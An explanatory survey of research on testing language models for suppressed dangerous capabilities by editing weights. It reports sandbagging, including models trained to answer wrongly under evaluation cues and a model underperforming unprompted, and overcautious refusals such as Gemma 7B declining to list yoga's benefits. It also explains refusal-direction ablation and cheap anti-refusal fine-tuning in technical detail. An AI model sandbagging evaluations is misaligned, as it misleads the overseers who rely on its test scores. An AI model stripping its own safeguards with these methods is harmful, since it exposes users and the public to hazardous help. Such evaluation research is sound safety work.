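# Testing for suppressed capabilities in language models by changing their weights

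## What does it mean for a capability to be present but suppressed?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, write programs and hold a conversation. Developers and government institutes test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and use the results to decide how much protection a model needs before release. These tests measure only how the model performs under test conditions. The result will be too low if the model has an ability that is held back, which may happen because of safety training, deliberate locking or the model's own behaviour. One way to check is to edit the model's stored parameters or train it a little further, and then run the test again.

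### One score, several explanations

A model can score no better than chance on a test even if it knows the answers. WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, has four options per question, so random guessing earns 25%. A model that scores 25% may be refusing to answer, picking options it knows are wrong, or failing because of how the prompt presents the question. The most obvious explanation is that it doesn't know the subject, and *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the test, interpreted low scores that way: such models "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use".

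A model sometimes fails a test because it never learned the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text with material on dual-use biology filtered out. The models kept their general knowledge but did poorly on the hazardous questions, even after as many as 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) started instead with a model that scored 70% on WMDP-Bio and applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Four of the resulting models scored between 24% and 26%. The best prompt-based attacks raised those four only to between 27% and 38%, while the best attacks that modified the model's internals raised them to between 57% and 71%. Some of the internal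 attacks trained the model on biology papers, so part of the gain could be new learning, but the training was very short. Before the attacks, these four models could not be distinguished by their scores from models that had never learned the material.

The effect of refusals on a model's score depends on how the test is graded. If a grader reads the model's written reply, a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Many multiple-choice tests ignore the reply and take whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used this method to detect knowledge behind refusals, but it missed much of that knowledge. Their model's score on WMDP-Bio fell from 64% to 28% after it was trained to refuse hazardous questions, and a small amount of fine-tuning on material that did not contain the tested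 knowledge raised it back to 57%.

Deliberate wrong answers can be detected from a test score alone only if the score is well below what guessing would produce. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, trained a small model to answer incorrectly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. On multiple-choice science questions, it scored 85% without that cue and 4% with it. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model must have used some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them. If it had scored 25%, its score would have been indistinguishable from that of a model that didn't know the answers.

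Failures of prompt and format are more ordinary, so evaluators can miss them. Li and colleagues used a standard set of prompts because models are sensitive to how a question is worded. The software around a model can also distort a result. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the evaluators for *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of long computer tasks, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The system then switched to an older model mid-task and noted the switch in a separate log, so anyone who read only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with the older model's work.

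A model that knows no biology can still score above 25%, the rate expected from random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. An intervention that raises a model's score from 25% to 46% might therefore have restored only ordinary test-taking habits and no knowledge of biology.

### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives informal but workable definitions. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt. The capability is *hidden* from a developer or an auditor if such a prompt exists and that party does not know it, so a capability behind a password is hidden from the auditor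 but not from whoever chose the password. A *suppressed* capability is one that the model possesses but does not exhibit because training or locking holds it back. It need not be hidden, because many people may know a prompt that gets around a refusal.

The condition depends mostly on what counts as "reasonable." A prompt doesn't qualify if it effectively supplies the ability in question. For example, if the task is to translate single words from French into English, the prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary, because a model that knew no French could look the words up.

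This rule allows even prompts that no ordinary user would type. Łucki and colleagues ran an automated search for a prefix that would undo the unlearning across WMDP-Bio questions, and found one that raised a model's accuracy from 30% to 54%. A single prefix can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so on this definition the model seems to have had much of the knowledge all along. Che and colleagues used only universal attacks for the same reason, because a string tuned to one question may simply force the model to output the right letter.

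One successful prompt shows that a model has a capability, but to show that the model lacks it, an evaluator would have to know that every reasonable prompt fails. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. Testing by prompt therefore gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, however many prompts the evaluator tries.

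The definition also deliberately excludes abilities that no prompt would reveal but a little fine-tuning would. This suits a model that its developer serves only through a controlled interface, but it is too narrow for a model whose weights anyone can download, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge. Under this definition, a gain after fine-tuning does not by itself show that the model already had the capability, since training can also teach a model something new.

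### Where suppression comes from

The most familiar source of suppression is refusal training. Developers train their models to decline requests that they consider harmful, and a capability test on a dangerous subject consists mostly of such requests.

More rarely, someone deliberately locks a capability by training the model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Researchers do this to create test cases with a known answer, but a dishonest developer could do it to pass an audit. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this possibility to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' emissions.

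Suppression can also be accidental. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) mentions shallow unlearning, which blocks the usual routes to a piece of knowledge without removing it. Another possible cause it mentions is anti-refusal training, in which a developer fine-tunes a model to comply with requests it would have refused. If that training addresses only explicit refusals, the model may stop refusing openly and instead do the task badly without saying so.

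Finally, a model may underperform of its own accord. Concealing ability by underperforming in an evaluation is usually called *sandbagging*. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats sandbagging as a real possibility: people could instruct a model to do worse on dangerous-capability tests, or the model could choose to, for instance to improve its chances of deployment. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a case in which OpenAI found one of its models underperforming without being instructed to. OpenAI had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, but a score that is too low misleads an evaluator whether or not the model has anything like a motive.

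### What there is to change inside a model

A model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training sets and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Its *activations* are the temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular text. For each token, the model passes a vector (a long list of numbers) through a stack of layers, and each layer reads the vector and adds its result to it. This running total is the *residual stream*. Because all the layers share it, it is a convenient place to look for a signal such as "refuse this request" and remove it.

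A model can score poorly on a subject even when its weights still store what it learned, because changing its activations alone can lower the score. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes an experiment on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, in which such a change lowered the score on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5% and barely affected general knowledge. The weights did not change, so whatever the model had learned about cybersecurity was still stored in them while it scored close to chance.

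There is some evidence that suppression is a separable mechanism in models that underperform, too. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal workings under honest and sandbagging conditions. They then switched off the attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) whose connections had changed most between the two conditions. This restored much of the suppressed performance and left honest performance largely intact.

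Further training, or *fine-tuning*, changes the weights. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the trainer supplies examples of good answers, called demonstrations, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to reproduce them. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the better ones more likely. RL requires only a way to recognise a good answer, which helps when nobody can write one. But if the model never produces a good answer, there is nothing to reward.

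Either kind of training can change all the weights or use *low-rank adapters* (LoRA), which take fewer computing resources to train. A layer's weights form large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves a table W unchanged and learns a correction BA, where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. The model then computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, which has about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers to learn, or 0.4% as many.

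### Why change the weights at all?

Evaluators begin with prompting because it requires no access to a model's internals and each attempt takes little effort. But prompting gives only a lower bound on capability, as described above, and Che and colleagues measured how much that matters. Across 65 models with unlearned biology, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of five prompt-based attacks on 64. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed attacks that it kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60. All 65 models derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the exact proportions may not carry over to other models.

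Prompting also has less of a computational advantage when it involves an automated search through thousands of candidate strings. In the same experiments, changing weights and activations took less computation than the leading prompt searches. If a model's weights are public, users can alter it themselves, so a developer who tests only the original hasn't tested the versions that users may run.

An outside evaluator may not have access to a model's weights, and a clumsy change to them can damage the model's general abilities. To check for such damage, researchers usually run a general test alongside the specific one. The common choice is MMLU, which *ICCU* (2026) describes as having roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports that WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, now has 3,668 questions: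 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. It is a proxy because its makers chose questions that are close to dangerous knowledge but don't contain it. MATH has 12,500 competition problems that require written reasoning. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard even for people with a search engine.

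### The recovered share

To compare interventions across models and tests, one needs a measure of how much of the missing performance came back. Where researchers have locked a model themselves, they know its *ceiling*, the score it reaches with the password. The *recovered share* is then

recovered share = (score after intervention − locked score) ÷ (ceiling − locked score).

Suppose a locked model scores 30%, reaches 60% after fine-tuning, and has a ceiling of 70%. Fine-tuning has recovered 30 of the 40 missing points, or 75%. Le and colleagues report recovering 94% to 101% of the missing points across eleven locked models. At 101%, the treated model slightly outscored its ceiling, which may be noise.

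The measure becomes unstable when the gap between the locked score and the ceiling is small. A one-point error in the final score shifts the share by 2.5 percentage points if the gap is 40 points, but by 25 if the gap is 4. Łucki and colleagues concentrated on biology because unlearning had lowered their model's cybersecurity score much less, so the cybersecurity results fluctuated.

If there is no password, the model's score before suppression can serve as an estimate of its full ability. By Łucki and colleagues' figures, the small fine-tuning job recovered about 80% of the score lost by the model trained to refuse. An evaluator who receives a finished model with an unknown history has neither a score with the password nor a score from before suppression, so they can measure how many points the model gains but not what fraction of the hidden ability they have recovered.

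## What does removing a model's refusal direction show?

If a model may be refusing questions it could answer, an evaluator can switch off its refusals and ask again. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that this takes only a small edit in many open chat models. In each model's activations, they found and removed a direction that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. The edit uses no example answers, so if the edited model answers a question correctly, the edit can't have taught it the answer.

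### Finding the direction

For each token, the residual stream holds a vector of a few thousand numbers (5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model). This vector is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in the same space. Many concepts, such as a text's sentiment or language, correspond roughly to directions. The further the point lies along a concept's arrow, the more strongly the model represents that concept.

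To find the arrow for refusal, the researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and records its activations just before it begins to reply. The researcher does the same with harmless requests, averages each group and subtracts:

d = (average on harmful requests) − (average on harmless requests).

Averaging cancels most differences between individual requests, such as topic and wording, so d mainly reflects how the two groups differ. Dividing d by its length gives r, a vector of length 1.

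Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction for every layer and for several token positions. They tested the candidates on separate requests and kept the one whose removal reduced refusals most. It also had to cause refusals of harmless requests when added, and leave replies to harmless requests nearly unchanged when removed. The name "refusal direction" therefore describes the direction's effect on the model's behavior. It is less clear what the direction represents, and they say that it could be something like "harm" or "danger".

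### Removing it from the activations or the weights

The product r·x measures how far an activation x extends along r. *Directional ablation* subtracts exactly that much:

x' = x − r(r·x).

For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then r·x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and x' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has no component along r, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. This removes one of the two dimensions here, but only one of 5,120 in a model with that many dimensions.

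Ablation applies this subtraction at every layer and every token while the model runs. *Weight orthogonalization* gets the same result by changing the model's weights once. Each layer adds an output Wt to the residual stream, where W is a table of weights and t is the layer's internal input. The edit replaces W with

W' = W − r rᵀW,

which removes from everything the layer writes the part that lies along r. A layer that used to write (2, 1) in the example above now writes (0.8, −0.6).

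To see that the two methods are equivalent, suppose the stream holds x before a layer writes to it and x + Wt afterwards. Ablating the sum gives

(x + Wt) − r(r·(x + Wt)) = [x − r(r·x)] + [W − r rᵀW]t.

If every earlier contribution has already lost its part along r, then r·x = 0 and the first bracket equals x. The result is x + W't, which is what the edited layer produces. The same reasoning applies to each layer in turn, starting from the table that turns tokens into vectors, so it holds only if the edit covers every component that writes to the stream. The edited model then needs no special step while it runs, and evaluators can run the same tests on it as on the original.

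### What the edit did to 13 models

Arditi and colleagues applied the method to 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer, and they often produced harmful content. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests more often. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

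The paper also reports results for six of the models on HarmBench, a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of 159 requests that each model complied with, as judged by HarmBench's classifier. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation.

| Model | Unmodified | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
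|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |

An evaluator who tested Llama 2 70B only with its default system prompt would have concluded that the edit barely worked. That prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, but its wording doesn't fully explain the difference, because the same prompt lowered the edited Qwen models' compliance by only 4 to 6 points. Llama 2 seems to respond more strongly to system prompts in general. Across 12 system prompts, the edited 7B model's compliance averaged 30% with a standard deviation of 23 points, compared with 77% and 6 points for Qwen 7B. So evaluators still need to vary the prompt after changing the weights.

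The edit did little damage to general abilities. Excluding the TruthfulQA benchmark, scores fell by less than 1% on average, and most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. All 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, topics close to those that models learn to refuse.

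These results suggest that a model's knowledge is largely separable from its refusals. If the knowledge depended heavily on the refusal direction, removing that direction should have lowered the model's scores broadly. There is also some evidence that the edit acts on the same thing as a successful prompt. In Qwen 1.8B, a string of nonsense text that gets the model past its refusals also suppressed the refusal direction to about the level seen on harmless requests. This result comes from one string in one model, but if it holds more widely, some prompt could usually also have brought out an ability that appears after the edit, which means the model possesses that ability in the sense defined earlier.

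The general benchmarks consist mostly of questions that the models would have answered even without the edit. They show that the edit leaves ordinary knowledge intact, but they don't measure how much hazardous knowledge the models were refusing to share. The next section describes later research that measured this "safety gap" directly.

### A compliant answer may be wrong

A high compliance rate doesn't measure dangerous ability, as an example from Arditi and colleagues shows. When asked how to make a bomb, the edited Gemma 7B wrote a confident tutorial based on baking soda and citric acid. This counts as compliance because the answer contained no refusal, but a safety classifier rated it harmless, and it is no evidence that the model could explain how to build a bomb.

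Because of such cases, each reply received two scores, one for typical refusal phrases and one for harmful content. The scores can also disagree in the other direction. One reply from the edited Qwen 72B opened with a refusal, then gave the harmful outline anyway. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) found that this happens often ("abliteration" is the popular name for this kind of edit). On 900 replies from edited models, a search for refusal phrases counted 72% as non-refusals, while a trained classifier counted 96%. Most of the disagreements were answers that still included a warning or disclaimer.

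Even a perfect refusal detector would measure only whether a model is willing to answer. Some graders also rate how specific and convincing a reply is, but a wrong answer can be both. To measure ability, an evaluator has to compare the edited model's accuracy with the original's, using questions with known answers or experts who can check the replies.

### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction is enough to suppress most refusals in the models they studied. This doesn't mean that refusal has only one direction, or that setting that direction to zero is the right way to remove it.

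Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, questioned the zero. Ablation assumes that a model with no tendency to refuse has an activation of zero along r. In practice, activations on harmless requests also extend some way along r, so zero may be a value that the model never normally produces. The authors' correction moves the activation to the harmless average, m, instead:

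x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·m).

In the earlier example, suppose that m = (1, 0.5). Then r·m = 1, and the corrected result is (0.8, −0.6) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, 0.2), which lies as far along r as an average harmless request does. A function with a constant term, here (0.6, 0.8), is called *affine*, hence the title.

Plain ablation already leaves many models coherent, so the correction makes little difference for them. But when Marshall and colleagues applied plain ablation to a model based on RWKV, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, the model produced strings of random characters. It wrote fluent text when they used the corrected version instead. An evaluator who saw only the random characters would have learned nothing about the model's capabilities.

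Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other refusal directions by training them to meet the same requirements, instead of averaging activations: removing the direction should produce answers to harmful requests, adding it should produce refusals, and replies to harmless requests should stay the same. In every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found *cones* of such directions. A cone contains every direction that can be made by mixing a few basic directions in positive amounts, and these cones had up to five basic directions. The weakest directions in the cones became less effective as the number of basic directions increased.

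Several refusal directions could still reflect a single mechanism. Even perpendicular directions can affect each other, because removing one in an early layer may change how strongly the other appears in later layers. Researchers therefore searched for directions whose removal left each other's strength unchanged at every layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing at least four of these together suppressed refusals better than removing the averaged direction. So removing a single direction can leave part of a model's refusal mechanism in place.

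The averaged direction may capture the recognition of harm rather than refusal. Arditi and colleagues filtered their data to harmful requests that the model tended to refuse and harmless ones that it tended to answer, so harmfulness and refusal coincide in it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguished the two by examining activations at the end of the user's instruction and at the fixed markers that follow it, which signal the start of a reply. Activations at the first position grouped by whether the request was harmful, and those at the second grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. Leaving out the markers lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96% to 59%. In a task designed to separate harmfulness from refusal, pushing activations along the harmfulness direction and along the refusal direction had opposite effects on the model's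 replies.

The 2024 directions came from the markers after the instruction, so they probably capture refusal more than harmfulness. If so, an edited model may still represent a request as harmful even though it no longer refuses. That would fit the disclaimers Young found. Such a model might also give vaguer answers than it could, but none of these experiments tested that.

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as human. Many of the directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles). When the researchers removed a direction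 based on safety refusals, the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the non-safety requests.

The different kinds of refusal also have a part in common. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 70% to 87% of refusals of harmful requests into non-refusals across three models. Directions based on a single kind did much worse on the same mixed test, and in Gemma 2 9B none exceeded 14%. An evaluator who removes too narrow a direction may therefore still receive replies that a request is unclear or impossible, and could mistake them for a lack of ability.

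### Reasoning models

All the edits above target a decision that the model makes just before it starts to reply. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought first, so they can decide at many more points. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models with up to 20 billion parameters, generating five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests and five final replies from each chain. Replies from the same chain of thought agreed with each other much more than replies that shared only the request, so the reasoning itself influenced whether the model refused.

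In one small model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1, compliance often depended on the first sentence of the model's reasoning. For one request, researchers made the model begin its reasoning with one of two sentences that meant nearly the same thing. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), its replies averaged 0.98 after one sentence and 0.00 after the other. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason about safety rules, the decision to comply or refuse formed more gradually.

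Removing a refusal direction made all four models more compliant, but less reliably than in chat models that don't reason first. It also did more damage, typically lowering scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% of their original value. A model that had solved 60% of the problems would then solve 42% to 57%. So the conclusion that refusing is separable from knowing holds less well for these models. This makes the 2024 results weaker evidence about current systems, since the leading models now generally reason before they reply. None of these experiments included a leading proprietary model.

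### When the edit hides the ability

An edit that damages a model can hide an ability that the model has. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a set of hazardous problems but refuses enough of them to score 55%. If an edit ends the refusals but also lowers the share of problems the model can solve by 19 points, the model would score 51%. The evaluator would see no gain and might conclude that the refusals had not hidden any ability.

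Removing a model's refusal direction can also reduce its general abilities. Young compared several ways of removing it and measured general abilities before and after on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Changes on GSM8K ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8 points in Yi-1.5-9B, whose score fell from 70.9% to 52.1%. Each result comes from a single run, but the margin of error was under 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a loss that large.

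The same edited model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU. A researcher who checked for damage with MMLU alone, as many do, would have missed the larger loss in mathematics. Mathematics may be more fragile because it takes several steps, and an error in any one spoils the final answer. Scores on tests of hazardous ability that require planning or calculation could fall for the same reason, so researchers should check for damage with harmless tasks that need similar skills.

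Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may rely on some of the same parts of the model. But two other versions of the edit left Yi-1.5-9B's mathematics score within about 1.5 points of the original, so the damage may come from how the edit was made and not from the loss of refusal. This is uncertain because Young reports refusal rates for only one of the methods, and the two less damaging versions may also have removed less refusal.

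Wollschläger and colleagues provide better evidence that the choice of direction matters. In Qwen2.5-14B, removing the averaged direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while removing their trained direction lowered it only to 67.9. Across seven models, the drop was about 40% smaller on average with the trained directions, which suppressed refusals about as well as the averaged ones. At least part of the drop seems to be a side effect of using an imprecise direction.

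*WRDO* (Evseev, Solodkin et al., 2026) argues that averaging all requests equally blends different kinds of refusal, and it gives some requests more weight when computing the direction. Its comparison shows that the strength of the edit also matters, because strong versions of the standard edit made scores on science questions and mathematics collapse. Another method was designed to keep the model's output on harmless text close to the original, yet it lowered one model's scores by 40 points on MMLU and 65 on GSM8K. This left the MMLU score near chance, as if the model had never learned the material.

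An edit can damage a model without removing all its refusals. Young reports both refusals and changes in predictions on harmless text for only one method. With that method, eight edited models still refused between 2 and 54 of 100 harmful requests, and the models that refused most also tended to have the largest changes in their predictions. StableLM-2-12B still refused 54 requests despite one of the largest changes. We can learn very little from an unchanged score in such a model, because refusals may still be hiding the ability and the edit may have impaired it.

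If the refusals are gone and performance on harmless tasks of the same kind hasn't dropped, but the score still doesn't rise, this suggests that refusal wasn't what kept the score low. The model may lack the ability, or something other than refusal may be suppressing it. For example, a password-locked model may hide an ability without refusing, so there may be no refusal to remove. Anti-refusal training, which also targets refusals, failed to unlock hidden abilities in later tests of this kind.

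## What does fine-tuning away refusals show, and how much do refusals hide?

Directional ablation removes refusals with one calculated edit. Anti-refusal training removes them by fine-tuning, usually on examples of compliant replies. It also works through the fine-tuning services that some developers offer for models whose weights they keep private. Unlike ablation, it trains the model on examples, so an evaluator has to consider whether the model learned anything from them.

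### The first experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They gave the models 330 other harmful instructions from 11 categories of misuse, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share of its replies that received the most harmful rating from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, and to about 80% with 50 or 100.

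Ten examples can hardly contain the knowledge needed to answer 330 instructions on other subjects, so the training must mostly have changed the models' willingness to answer. In support of this, Qi and colleagues also found that even ten examples with no harmful content raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of top-rated replies from 0% to 87.3%.

Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened refusals, though less. After training on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, the share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama 2's share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A company can therefore accidentally remove some of a model's refusals while adapting it to its business. Developers still face this problem. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a repair for models that refuse far less after training on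 a specialist subject.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned away most of the model's refusals with one GPU and a budget of less than $200. The original 70B model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the fine-tuned one refused 5 (0.6%). The fine-tuned model also refused few requests to infringe copyright, a category missing from the training examples. The researchers also checked whether the training had damaged the model. Its MMLU score went from 62% to 63%, and its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday common sense, went from 82% to 83%.

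### Why so little training is enough

Safety training seems to act mainly on the first few words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this *shallow safety alignment*. They took harmful answers and, at each position, compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of the base model it came from. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

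D = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the safety-trained model's probability for a token, q is the base model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero if the two models agree exactly.

Suppose a base model opens with a refusal 10% of the time and the safety-trained model does so 95% of the time. If we treat the opening as a choice between refusing and not refusing, D = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.90), or about 2. If, further into the answer, the base model splits its probability 50–50 between two words and the safety-trained model splits it 52–48, D is less than 0.001. In the Llama 2 and Gemma models the researchers measured, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

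The researchers also tried the reverse, making base models with no safety training begin their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. A model trained on ordinary language can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training has to supply little more than the opening.

This also explains why a few training steps can undo safety training. For each token in an example answer, the training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to that token. The derivative of this loss with respect to the token's score, the number that the model converts into a probability, is p − 1. Training therefore pushes the score up by an amount proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.95 for a token with a probability of 5% and 0.02 for one with a probability of 98%. A safety-trained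 model gives a compliant opening a very low probability, so the opening gets nearly the largest possible push. In the 2024 experiments, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and found the largest changes in the first few tokens. Its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. When they limited how far fine-tuning could change the first tokens, it removed less of the safety training, which suggests that most of the effect comes from changes to these tokens.

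In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) use similar reasoning to explain why safety training becomes shallow. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already gives the rest of it high probability, so training has little to correct in the later words. They prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the sensitivity of its predictions to the weights is below C√(2ε), where C is a constant. This limit is 0.2C for ε = 0.02 and 0.02C for ε = 0.0002. Such near-certainty is an idealisation. In two Llama models the probabilities rose sharply after the refusal's opening, but Lyu and colleagues count values of around 0.5 as high, because a sentence can usually continue in many ways.

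There may be other causes. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points out that an early token is part of the context for every later one, so the weights that affect it receive a training signal from many positions. The training examples may also contribute, because people rarely write a refusal that starts halfway through a harmful answer, so a model trained on their examples doesn't learn to stop there.

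A different training method can extend the effect of safety training to later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of training with a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, and has the model assess the request in writing before it commits to an answer. Reasoning models, as described above, can also decide to refuse partway through their chain of thought, so the account based on the first few tokens fits them less well than it fits chat models that answer at once.

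### Do newer models keep their refusals?

Fine-tuning still removes refusals from more recent open models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine interventions, eight of them forms of fine-tuning, on 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. For each model and intervention, they searched over 40 training settings and kept the most harmful result that lost no more than 10% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They graded replies with StrongREJECT, which scores a reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1 on how compliant, specific and convincing it is. Every model rose above 0.74 after at least one intervention, including five that other researchers had trained to resist this kind of change.

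Larger models resisted harmful fine-tuning no better. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 afterward, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to bring refusals of unsafe prompts close to 0% in its own open model, gpt-oss, without lowering the model's abilities on tests such as GPQA.

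Without the limit on lost ability, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced a model whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. That model looked very dangerous on StrongREJECT, but it had lost much of the knowledge that would make its answers useful.

StrongREJECT scores also depend on both a model's willingness to answer and the quality of its writing. After the interventions, the Llama 3 chat models scored somewhat higher than their base models. The two groups refused at about the same rate, and Hossain and colleagues attribute the chat models' higher scores to better answers. As with ablated models, a separate measure of the model's knowledge is needed to find out how much ability the refusals had hidden.

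### The safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the Berkeley research organisation FAR.AI, defines the *safety gap* as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Ideally, one would measure this gap with realistic dangerous questions and expert answers. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, so they took two simpler measures separately and combined them.

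The first measure is accuracy on WMDP, and the second is compliance with 1,111 open-ended dangerous requests: 283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. A language model wrote these requests, a safety classifier removed the harmless ones, and StrongREJECT's grader judged whether each reply complied. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives the estimate of effective dangerous capability. As a separate check for damage, Claude 3.5 Haiku rates the quality of the tested model's answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

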